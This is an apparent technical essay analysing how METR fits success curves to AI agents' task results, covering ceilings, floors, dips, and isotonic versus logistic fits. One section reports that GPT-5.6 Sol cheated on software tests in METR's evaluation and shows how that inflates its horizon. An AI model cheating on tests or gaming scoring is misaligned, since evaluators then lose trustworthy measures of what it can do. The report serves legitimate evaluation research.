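The 99% horizon is the most sensitive to broken tasks. Kwa points out in his January note for METR that if broken or unfair tasks made the benchmark level off at 98%, METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon to be zero. That would be correct for a curve that can represent a ceiling, but METR's two-parameter curve always reaches 99% at some task length, so it would still give a positive number, such as the 19 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. Just one broken task would make up 1.5% of the 66 in SWAA. METR gives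 this sensitivity as one of its reasons for not publishing 99% horizons, along with the difficulty of designing very short tasks and timing people on them.

A ceiling also makes it less clear which 50% horizon to report. Wichmann and Hill define an observer's threshold from F alone, leaving out lapses and guesses, because they want to measure perception. The equivalent for an agent is h\*, which is 60 minutes in every row of the table. If broken tasks cause the ceiling, h\* better summarizes what the agent can do, since a different suite might not have those faults. If the agent's own slips cause it, the horizon calculated from the full curve is more useful, since those slips will also affect anyone who hands work to the agent.

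### Passing long tasks by luck or by cheating

A floor lengthens horizons, especially at low success levels. With h\* = 60 minutes, β = 1, no ceiling and a floor of 5%, the 50% horizon is 67 minutes instead of 60, and the 10% horizon is 18 hours instead of 9. If the floor is at or above the success level, the curve never falls below that level and the horizon is infinite. Kwa and colleagues describe this case when they say that an artificial general intelligence could have an infinite horizon. If it succeeded at least 50% of the time on every task that human experts can do, its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length.

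The standard reason for including a floor is that models can pass some tasks by guessing. Three of the five SWAA families are multiple choice: picking a file, deciding which team should investigate an alert, and routing a request. The other two ask for a missing word of code or the answer to a simple sum. Kwa and colleagues had people attempt each multiple-choice task four times and each of the others three times, for 249 attempts in total. From that total, 51 of the final 66 tasks are multiple choice if the attempts cover only those tasks, or between 31 and 36 if they also include the five tasks that METR discarded.

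Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. With a floor at that rate, no ceiling and β = 1, the 50% horizon is twice h\*. GPT-2's published horizon is 2 seconds, so correcting for guesses might reduce it to about 1 second. That would add one doubling to the roughly 12 between GPT-2 and o3. Kwa argues in his January note that the growth trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

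Guessing can't give recent agents a floor, because the multiple-choice questions are all among the shortest tasks, which these agents would nearly always pass anyway. In educational testing, each question has its own guessing parameter, c. METR's curve would need a c that also applied to ten-hour engineering tasks, which can't be passed by picking one of four options.

Lenient scoring is a more plausible source of passes on long tasks. METR's suite relies on automatic scoring, and a script can accept work that a careful reviewer would reject. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. That doesn't show that the scripts are equally lenient at every length, since a long task may give a script more chances to miss an error or to catch one.

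A few passes on long tasks can also raise the right-hand end of the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of between 0 and 50% on four of the five 8-hour RE-Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of between 86% and 100% on the same four. Leaving out METR's public tasks, which include these, cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and Barry attributes this almost entirely to RE-Bench. He considers the passes legitimate and notes that the agent is particularly good at optimisation tasks. A constant floor would describe these results badly, because they depend on the type of task.

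Cheating can have a much larger effect. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs in which the agent cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as passes | over 270 hours | not given |

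METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

Adding a floor to the curve wouldn't solve the problem, because the rate of cheating varies across tasks. An agent can cheat only where the task or its scoring allows it. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so cheating in this evaluation heavily affected the tasks that matter most for the horizon.

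If cheating counts as failure, an agent that cheats on a short task it could have solved honestly adds a failure on an easy task to the data. That failure influences the fit as much as any other such failure, so a high rate of cheating could produce an apparent ceiling.

Wichmann and Hill note that the log-likelihood is as sensitive to unexpected passes near 0% as it is to unexpected failures near 100%. Unexpected passes affect weak agents more than strong ones. If an agent with a ten-minute horizon and a slope of 1 passes an 8-hour task, that pass lowers the log-likelihood by 3.9. For Claude Opus 4.6, even a pass on a 30-hour task lowers it by only 1, because the curve predicts a 37% success rate at that length.

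### Can the data show where the limits are?

Estimating a ceiling requires tasks so easy that only a slip or a fault could explain a failure. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to a software package for fitting psychometric curves, simulates an observer who completes 3,000 trials at five stimulus strengths and never lapses. The stimuli are all too weak to make any trial that easy, so the observer still gets 15% of the easiest trials wrong.

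The best-fitting curve has a lapse rate of 6.6% and a slope of 1.27, although the true values are 0 and 1. Curves with lapse rates of 0 and 10% fit about equally well. Within the range of the data, the three curves are practically identical, because a lower ceiling can make up for a steeper slope and a shifted midpoint. They differ noticeably only for stimuli stronger than any in the experiment. After 3,000 trials, the estimate of the lapse rate is only slightly more precise than the analysis's starting assumption.

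The same trade-off appears in time horizons. The table compares METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 with a curve that has a 95% ceiling and passes through the same 50% and 80% points. The curve with the ceiling has a slope of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for METR's.

| Human time | Success rate, no ceiling | Success rate, 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 37% | 36% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 70% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 89% |
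| 1 minute | 98% | 94% |
| 3 seconds | 99.7% | 95% |

For tasks between 70 minutes and 30 hours long, the curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so we can't tell from results on long tasks whether there is a ceiling.

For recent agents, the SWAA tasks could supply the easy trials that the Palamedes simulation lacked. If all 66 tasks took three seconds, an agent with Claude Opus 4.6's curve would fail about 0.2 of them on average without a ceiling, and 3.4 if broken tasks caused a 95% ceiling. METR's data are therefore probably enough to detect a 95% ceiling on these tasks, but not a 99.5% ceiling, which would add only a third of a failed task on average. Even if an agent passed every run of all 66, it could still fail up to 4.4% of tasks like these (the upper 95% limit).

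A ceiling measured on SWAA may not apply to longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues used a simple prompt for the SWAA tasks, but HCAST and RE-Bench require an agent to run commands and work with files. An agent can therefore fail a two-minute HCAST task because of a tool error that would be impossible on a multiple-choice question. The formula uses the same ceiling for all task lengths, but fitting METR's suite may require at least two.

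An informal attempt to fit a floor and a ceiling to METR's data ran into these difficulties. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, fitted a four-parameter S-curve, apparently to each task's success rate averaged over all the agents. The estimated ceiling was slightly above 100% with the SWAA tasks included and 70% without them. Both estimated floors were slightly below zero. The commenter had language models do the work with little checking, and advised readers to discount the results accordingly.

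Unconstrained fits are known to produce impossible success rates, above 100% or below zero. Wichmann and Hill warn that the best-fitting lapse rate can be negative, and that it can be misleadingly large when an observer performs well but has no trials at high performance levels. The 70% ceiling looks like the result of a lapse rate overestimated in this second way. It may also come from averaging across agents. If weak agents fail even the shortest HCAST tasks, the average success rate levels off well below 100%, even if every strong agent passes those tasks. The average is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling for any one agent.

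The floor is harder to estimate than the ceiling. Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. There are no data near the bottom of the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. Weaker agents have tasks far beyond their horizons, but too few to estimate a floor well. On the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, a 2% floor would add only about 0.6 of a pass to the one to three expected from an agent with a ten-minute horizon.

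Letting the ceiling vary also doesn't guarantee better estimates of the other parameters. Wichmann and Hill's simulations suggested that a free lapse rate, limited to a narrow range, made estimates of the threshold and slope essentially unbiased. Prins tried to replicate this in 2012 and instead found systematic biases in both estimates.

A fitted ceiling can compensate for errors in the rest of the curve. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2005), in *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function*, found in simulations that when the fitted curve had a different form from the true one, every parameter estimate was wrong except the threshold. If agents' failure rates have the heavy tail of a Cauchy curve, fitting a logistic curve with a free ceiling could produce a ceiling of about 95% where none exists. The 50% horizon would probably be affected least, since it corresponds to the threshold.

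Fixing the ceiling at 100% is an assumption too. *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that researchers often set the lapse rate to zero or a small constant without checking it, and that a wrong value can bias the parameter they care about. The exact ceiling matters a great deal for a 90% or 99% horizon, but little for limiting the influence of failed easy tasks. A single failure can lower the log-likelihood by at most 4.6 with a ceiling of 99%, 5.3 with 99.5% and 6.9 with 99.9%.

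The Palamedes guide recommends adding very easy trials, assuming a realistic range for the lapse rate in advance, and estimating one lapse rate for several conditions together. For several observers, it recommends a joint analysis in which each observer has a separate lapse rate but the estimates inform one another. METR could treat agents the same way to account for slips, since their frequency probably varies between agents. A single ceiling for all agents would make sense for broken tasks, which every agent fails. But the sample would still contain only 66 SWAA tasks, however many agents attempted them.

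Reading the failed runs may be more informative than any of these fits. METR already looks for spurious failures when it sets up an agent, and repairs tasks it finds faulty. If broken tasks alone caused a 99.5% ceiling, about one of TH1.1's 228 tasks would be broken. A reviewer could find it by checking the easy tasks that strong agents always fail, but a fitted curve could not detect it.

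## Do success rates ever rise, or fail to fall, as tasks get longer?

METR's curve can only fall as tasks get longer, even with a floor or ceiling added. It therefore can't represent a reversal, meaning a range of task lengths over which success rises. METR's results contain some apparent reversals, mostly among small groups of tasks.

Over the suite as a whole, success clearly falls as tasks get longer. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* recalculated the trend for METR's agents and found that each doubling of human time lowers their average success rate by 7.2 percentage points with the SWAA tasks included and by 7.6 points without them. Length predicts success less well without SWAA, with an R² of 0.51 instead of 0.83. One of METR's authors replied that this is expected with a narrower range of lengths, since length would explain none of the variation in success if every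 task took 47 minutes.

### The 2–4 hour dip

The best-known irregularity is in the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* reports that it passed about 60% of tasks between 1 and 2 hours long and none between 2 and 4 hours, but Kwa and colleagues report that it completed some tasks longer than 4 hours.

Only 14 tasks were between 1 and 4 hours long, and only six of those were longer than 2 hours. Most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, security puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. The post's author, shash42, suspects that Anthropic avoided training Claude on such tasks because hacking skills are dangerous, but the post has no evidence about Anthropic's training. Kwa and colleagues list capture-the-flag contests among the areas where newer agents tended to outperform older ones, which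 counts somewhat against this suspicion.

The human times may understate how hard the contests are. A contest can depend on spotting one trick. People who spot it finish quickly, and METR discards the times of people who don't.

The dip is little evidence, however, that success rises again after 4 hours. Success could instead drop to 10% at 2 hours and stay there. The agent would then fail all six tasks in the 2–4 hour band 53% of the time, if the tasks were independent, and would still pass an occasional longer one. On RE-Bench, whose tasks METR lists at 8 hours, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 4% of its runs. The dip is better evidence that success falls more abruptly than METR's curve allows.

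Even that evidence is limited. METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts a success rate of about 26% in the middle of the 2–4 hour band. If the agent always passes or always fails any given task, it has a 17% chance of failing all six tasks. If the true success rate were 40%, that chance would be 5%.

These figures depend on how similar the tasks are and how much the agent's results vary between runs. If the six contests are so similar that they amount to three independent tasks, the 5% becomes 22%. If a third of tasks give mixed results over repeated runs, the 5% falls below 1%, because the agent must then fail every run of those tasks too.

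The post also picked out this band because it looked odd. Kwa and colleagues tested 16 AI systems. If each system had one band with a 5% chance of looking this odd, and the systems' results were independent, at least one such band would appear more than half the time. The real chance is lower, because the systems tend to fail the same tasks.

The 60% success rate on 1–2 hour tasks is uncertain as well. The post gives it a margin of 15 percentage points, about what we get by treating all the runs on those eight tasks as independent. If the agent either passes every run of a task or fails every run, the margin is about 34 points. METR's curve predicts 41% for these tasks, which is outside the narrower margin but well inside the wider one.

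### Does the dip persist in newer data?

It is unclear whether the dip persists in TH1.1 or for 2026 agents. In December 2025, shash42 suggested Claude Opus 4.5 might still do badly on 2–4 hour tasks. A commenter who compared METR's bar charts by eye thought the model's progress on these tasks was about a month ahead of trend.

TH1.1 has 157 HCAST tasks, compared with 97 in the original suite, so one group of contests should affect the results less. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in the new suite, but their analysis can't show whether success ever rises with task length, because the curve they fit cannot rise. METR's raw data are public, so a direct test is possible.

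Such a test would have to allow for the noise in success rates when a band contains few tasks. Near its horizon, METR's GPT-5 agent always passed a third of the tasks, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, the average over six tasks has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, however many times the agent attempts each task.

Measured success can rise by chance from one band of task lengths to the next even when the true success rate is falling. Suppose one band near an agent's horizon has eight tasks, and the next band, with tasks twice as long, has six. If the true curve is logistic with β = 1, success falls by 17 percentage points between them, but the longer band still has a higher measured success rate about 22% of the time. With β = 0.6, this happens about 32% of the time. Apparent reversals in METR's bar charts should therefore be common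 even if every agent's true curve falls steadily.

### Reversals caused by the mix of tasks

A real reversal can occur even if longer tasks are no easier, other things being equal. In the invented example below, success falls with length on both security contests and other tasks, and the reversal occurs because the proportion of contests changes with length.

| Human time | Success on contests | Success on other tasks | Share of contests | Average success |
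|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 hours | 30% | 70% | 25% | 60% |
| 2–4 hours | 15% | 55% | 80% | 23% |
| 4–8 hours | 5% | 40% | 10% | 37% |

The average success rate rises from 23% to 37% because fewer of the longest tasks are contests. Adding more tasks without changing the mix at each length would confirm the rise. It would disappear only if every length had the same mix, or if each kind of task had its own curve.

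Differences between kinds of task can be much larger than this. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on computer use. If a suite contained mostly computer-use tasks at around ten minutes and mostly software tasks at around an hour, the agent would succeed more often on the longer tasks.

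*Where's my ten minute AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI performance on short and long tasks at a time when the best agents could do tasks of roughly an hour. The best AI systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds, while people scored about 73%. Yet AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

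The mix of tasks can also make success fall faster than length alone would. Kwa and colleagues scored HCAST and RE-Bench tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", counting features such as unclear scoring, limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. Each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rate, relative to what the task's length predicted. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, so some of the decline along METR's curve may reflect messiness, and a group of long but tidy tasks could produce a bump in success rates.

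### RE-Bench and the meaning of eight hours

All RE-Bench tasks are listed at 8 hours, but this figure means something different from the human times of most other tasks. For HCAST, METR sets a target score and measures how long successful people take to reach it. For RE-Bench, people had 8 hours to get the best score they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who spent 7 to 9 hours.

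The difficulty of a RE-Bench task therefore depends on how well people did in the time allowed. If they made most of their progress in the first two hours, an agent could pass by doing slightly better than people had done by then. The pass mark could also be too strict, since Kwa and colleagues note that the people attempting RE-Bench could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

RE-Bench results have varied widely around what METR's curves predict for 8-hour tasks. The predictions below are calculated from published horizons and slopes. The first two rows use the original seven RE-Bench tasks, and the other rows use the five in TH1.1.

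| Agent | Success predicted on 8-hour tasks | Success on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |
| o3 | 17% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | at least 77% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is a minimum because Barry's March 2026 note for METR gives the model's results on only four of the five tasks. It averaged 97% on those four, which its fitted curve predicts only for tasks of about three minutes. The curve predicts even the minimum, 77%, only for tasks of about an hour and a half. So on this small group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 does better at 8 hours than its curve predicts for 2 or 4.

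Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of one of these tasks, turning a small language model into a chatbot, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run. The success rate also rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 83% with Opus 4.6 on a symbolic regression task from HCAST, in which the agent has to work out a hidden function. Kwa and colleagues had earlier named symbolic regression as one of the hardest tasks for its length. A task that is unusually hard for one agent can therefore be easy for the next, so the bumps and dips in the success curve may move.

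RE-Bench is the main reason the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to about 7 when the fit uses only private tasks. Barry found that leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon of most other agents by no more than 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks from the suite, and simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

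Neither horizon is obviously the right one. The private-task horizon excludes a kind of work that the agent does very well. The full-suite horizon includes five tasks of that kind, which strongly affect a curve that has few other tasks near its horizon.

Using a pass mark to turn agents' scores into passes and failures also affects the estimated horizon. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They thought continuous scoring made better use of the RE-Bench results but overstated recent agents' horizons, because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human-level performance half the time.

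### When more human time doesn't mean more difficulty

METR found one case where changing a task made people take longer but seemed to make it easier for an agent. The task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers. Kwa and colleagues replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. The average human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%.

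The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report". The agent often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions left out the name, it searched more broadly and found the report more often. This is one task, and the difference could be chance. If each version had about 50 runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally hard for o1.

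Whether success falls with task length can also depend on whose time we use to measure length. Kwa and colleagues took several software issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long its maintainers and outside contractors needed. They had both times for four of the issues. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a maintainer would accept the work unchanged.

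| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four issues have the same maintainer time, yet the agents' scores on them range from 0 to 1. Scores do fall as the contractors' times get longer, apart from one small rise for o1. Four issues are too few to prove much, but they suggest that times from people who know the code can understate how hard an issue is for an agent. METR's human times come mostly from people without that familiarity.

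### Task sets where length hardly matters

Other task sets show much weaker links between length and success. SWE-Lancer contains about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. In a January note for METR, Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI model's success rate. He would expect price to be a decent guide to hours of work, and says he doesn't know why there is no correlation.

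One possible reason is that prices also depend on urgency, the client's budget and how many freelancers want the job. But this noise would have to be very large to hide a strong relationship completely. If the errors from using price to measure hours varied as much as the hours themselves, they would only roughly halve the slope.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* measures the relationship between success and task length with far more tasks than METR. The researchers started from descriptions of work in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and created 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work estimated how long the task would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. By these estimates, most of the tasks would take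 between 1 and 10 hours.

The models succeeded on 60% of the examples overall. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points in the success rate. METR's slopes use the natural logarithm of human time, so the equivalent β is about 0.12.

To compare the two datasets, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length from METR's 2025 data, which corresponds to a β of 0.47. METR's fits for individual agents are about twice as steep, with β between about 0.8 and 1. The Mertens estimate may be lower because it pools agents of different ability, which flattens the curve. The worker survey's slope is roughly a seventh to a ninth as steep as those for individual METR agents. Pooling doesn't seem to explain that gap, because the survey's curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than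 its pooled one.

The slope also varies between kinds of work. It is clearly negative in 11 of 22 occupation groups and indistinguishable from zero in the other 11.

| Occupation group | Ratings | Success rate | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
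| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | +0.07 | 0.20 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | +0.21 | 0.43 |

Five groups have positive estimated slopes, but all of these could easily be due to chance, so the survey doesn't show that success rises with task length in any of them. The estimate for healthcare practitioners, based on over 5,000 ratings, is precise enough to rule out a slope anywhere near METR's.

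The slope for computer and mathematical work is nearly the same as for the whole survey, so METR's focus on software can't by itself explain why its curves are steeper. Mertens and colleagues also found that leaving out METR's shortest tasks changes METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. They think it matters more that METR's tasks have relatively definite answers, while theirs are often open-ended.

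The survey's design probably also flattens the curve. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. The computer and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average. Fitting a 20-hour job into this format probably removes much of what makes long work difficult, such as finding information, editing many files and correcting earlier mistakes. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out work with files and software, but they argue that the word limit, if anything, made long tasks harder for the models.

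Task selection may have had a similar effect. The researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. If long tasks miss this threshold more often than short ones, the long tasks that remain will be unusually suitable for AI. METR's selection may have the opposite effect. Kwa says that METR mostly builds tasks that AI models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two, so its newest and longest tasks may be unusually hard for the agents available at the time.

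Rating mistakes would also flatten the curve, though Mertens and colleagues expect noise in the ratings to make little difference to their estimates. Wrongly accepting bad answers raises the curve's floor, and wrongly rejecting good ones lowers its ceiling. If raters made each mistake 20% of the time, the slope in the middle would shrink by 40%. Raters would have to make each mistake about 37% of the time to reduce METR's pooled slope to the survey's, so rating mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

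### What flat curves do to a horizon

A 50% horizon is of little use when the success curve is nearly flat. The horizons below come from the curves Mertens and colleagues fitted at three quality standards.

| Standard | Overall success | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 0.2 seconds |

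Depending on the standard used, the same survey answers give horizons from a fifth of a second to 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. At the highest standard, success is below 50% at every length in the survey, so the agent has no meaningful 50% horizon, but the formula still produces one by extending the line far beyond the data. At the lowest standard, the 50% horizon is 100 hours but the 80% horizon is only about 2.6 seconds.

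With a slope as shallow as the survey's, small changes in performance also have a large effect on the 50% horizon. Raising success by 2.5 percentage points at every length near the middle of the curve multiplies the horizon by 2.3, whereas with β = 1 the same improvement lengthens it by about 11%.

For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by changes in success rates. In their data, the task length that models can manage at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but the failure rate takes between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve.

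If the fitted slope is positive, the 50% "horizon" is the length above which, rather than below which, the agent passes more than half of tasks, and the 80% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon. Reporting the slope alongside the horizon would make this easy to spot.

### Curves that cross 50% several times

The 50% horizon is ambiguous if an agent's success rate falls below 50% and then rises back above it as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has success rates of 75%, 60%, 40%, 35%, 55%, 60% and 20% in seven task-length bands, starting with 15–30 minutes and doubling each time up to 16–32 hours. Its success rate falls below 50% at 1 hour, rises above it at 4 hours and falls below it again at 16 hours.

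The next table compares four ways of choosing a single horizon, with every band weighted equally. The last column shows the result if success in the 8–16 hour band is 75% instead of 60%, a difference of about one task in a band of six or seven.

| Method | Horizon with 60% at 8–16 hours | Horizon with 75% at 8–16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First fall below 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Last fall below 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
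| Logistic curve | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Best fit that never rises | 1 hour | 16 hours |

The logistic curve puts the horizon inside the dip. The best-fitting curve that never rises is more flexible, but it replaces the success rates in the four bands between 1 and 16 hours with their average. That average is 47.5% in the first case and 51.25% in the second, so one extra task moves the horizon from the short end of the flat part to the long end.

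A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* suggested setting the time horizon at the start of the first task-length band in which an agent's success rate falls below 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this would give 2 hours instead of 59 minutes, assuming its success rate was above 50% in every shorter band. The rule gives one answer whenever success falls below 50% in any band, but bad luck in a single band of easy tasks could make the horizon far too short.

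Another commenter had tried reporting a set of possible horizons. The method estimates the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, then keeps every length at which a rate of 50% is consistent with the data. The set can contain gaps, so there is no need to choose between lengths if the success rate crosses 50% more than once. The commenter found that the resulting intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because METR's curve fit also uses results on tasks far from the horizon to estimate it.

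A curve may also stay above 50% throughout the suite, as some of Barry's local averages for Claude Opus 4.6 did after he added noise to the human times. The data then give only a lower limit on the horizon. A logistic curve would still give a specific estimate by extending its slope past the longest tasks.

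## Do freer curves predict better, and what shape do they find?

A flexible curve can follow a plateau or a sudden drop that METR's logistic curve would miss, but it can also follow accidents of the task suite, such as a few security puzzles that happen to be hard. Researchers tell the two apart by fitting the curve to some of the tasks and checking its predictions on the rest. On METR's data, using the same flexible curve for all agents has clearly improved predictions, while giving each agent its own hasn't. The evidence for the shared curve comes from a single suite.

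### How the freer fits work

Isotonic regression assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent's success rates in six equally large bands of task length are 90%, 70%, 75%, 40%, 50% and 10%. Success rises from the second band to the third, so the method replaces both rates with their average, 72.5%. It also replaces the fourth and fifth rates with their average, 45%. If an average were higher than the rate in the band before it, the method would merge those bands too, repeating until no rate rose. The result is a descending staircase, which has the smallest squared error on these data of any curve that never rises. Here the staircase drops from 72.5% to 45% at a single task length, so the agent's 50%, 60% and 70% horizons are all the same.

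A monotone spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, and more knots let it bend in more places. One way to keep it from changing direction is to add up curves that each rise over part of the range and are level elsewhere, with no negative coefficients. The sum can't fall, so subtracting it from a constant gives a curve that can't rise.

Local regression (LOESS) has no such constraint, so its estimates can rise with task length if the data do. At each task length, it fits a straight line to a window of the nearest tasks, giving closer tasks more weight, and uses the line's value at that length as the estimate. With the usual weights, a task halfway to the edge of the window counts 67% as much as one at the centre, and a task nine-tenths of the way counts 2%.

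All of these methods make fewer assumptions than a logistic curve, but their estimates at each task length depend mostly on tasks of similar length. Failures on 10-minute tasks affect a logistic estimate of the 50% horizon even if the horizon is 12 hours. A rolling average over tasks within a factor of two would use only tasks between 6 and 24 hours. If there were 30 such tasks, and the agent always passed half and always failed the rest, the average would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. On a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's, an error of that size moves the horizon by a factor of 1.8.

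More data also helps the freer methods less. Halving the error takes eight times as much data for an isotonic fit but four times as much for a logistic fit, because isotonic error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size and logistic error with the square root.

### Leaving out one task family at a time

In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard logistic fit. Four of them have no fixed S-shape: an isotonic fit, a monotone spline with 15 knots, LOESS with half the data in each window, and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length. He fitted a separate curve for each agent.

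He tested predictions for one agent and one task family at a time. He refitted the curve without that agent's runs on any task in the family, then predicted the results of those runs. He scored the predictions by squared error and by log-loss (the negative log-likelihood per run), and combined the scores with METR's usual family weights. He left out whole families because tasks within one can be nearly identical, so an agent's results on some would help predict its results on the others.

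A logistic curve with one slope for all agents predicted best on both measures. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions, including METR's own and the one with a 99.5% ceiling, scored close to one another. Barry doesn't include the isotonic fit, the monotone spline or the rolling average in that group. LOESS may have done better than those three because its window contains half the data, which keeps the curve smooth. Barry warns that he spent little time on each method and that some may be poorly configured.

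Barry arrived at the shared slope while correcting METR's mistaken penalty, which had pulled every agent's slope towards zero. He tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead, which seemed more sensible, and predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, until every agent had the same slope. If agents' slopes differed enough to improve predictions, pulling them only part of the way should have worked best. The differences between fitted slopes therefore seem to be mostly noise, although a test that averages over agents could miss one agent whose slope really is unusual.

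The horizons he gives for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a shared slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.60 when the agent has its own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already used a fixed slope for a different reason. It estimates horizons on benchmarks that publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a slope and a horizon for each agent, so it sets the slope to the average from METR's own suite, "roughly 0.6". That figure probably uses base-2 logarithms, which would make β about 0.87.

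Any logistic fit makes the predicted weighted total of passes equal the agent's actual total. Once the shared slope is fixed, that total is the only part of the agent's results that affects its horizon. If the tasks carry equal weight, an agent that passes ten easy tasks and fails ten hard ones gets the same horizon as an agent that does the reverse.

That explains why *How to game the METR plot* could recover the exponential trend in horizons from only each agent's overall accuracy, the task lengths and a constant slope of 0.7. The post takes this as a sign that horizons may add little to ordinary benchmark accuracy. With a constant slope, a horizon is just accuracy converted into minutes, and Barry's test suggests that an agent's own slope does not help predict its results on new families. But the conversion needs a suitable spread of task lengths. METR warns that its version can be badly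 wrong for horizons far from a benchmark's median task length, and recommends using results on individual tasks where they exist.

METR's published horizons still use a separate slope for each agent.

### An isotonic fit that beat the logistic

Gabor Gulyas (2026) judges isotonic regression more favourably in the self-published *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*. He compared it with METR's logistic on 18 agents released between March 2023 and December 2025, using 5-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each from the other four.

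| | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Brier score (mean squared error) | 0.1212 | 0.1115 |
| Held-out log-loss | 0.376 | 0.368 |
| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | 121 days | 130 days |

The isotonic fit's error is 8% lower on the Brier score and 2% lower on log-loss. We might expect a smaller gain on log-loss because the isotonic fit is a step function, which can predict exactly 0% or 100% where all nearby runs have the same outcome. A single held-out run with the opposite outcome would then make the log-loss infinite, so anyone scoring the fit this way has to keep its predictions slightly above 0% and below 100%.

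Gulyas doesn't state whether his folds keep task families together. If they don't, that could explain why his result differs from Barry's. Suppose a family has ten tasks of about 20 minutes, the agent passes them all, and a logistic curve predicts 60% at that length. If the folds split the family, each held-out task leaves about eight of its siblings in the training data. Those siblings might raise the staircase to 85% at that length, cutting the squared error on the held-out task from 0.16 to 0.02. The logistic curve would hardly move, because it also has to fit tasks of other lengths. If the whole family were held out, the staircase would lose this advantage.

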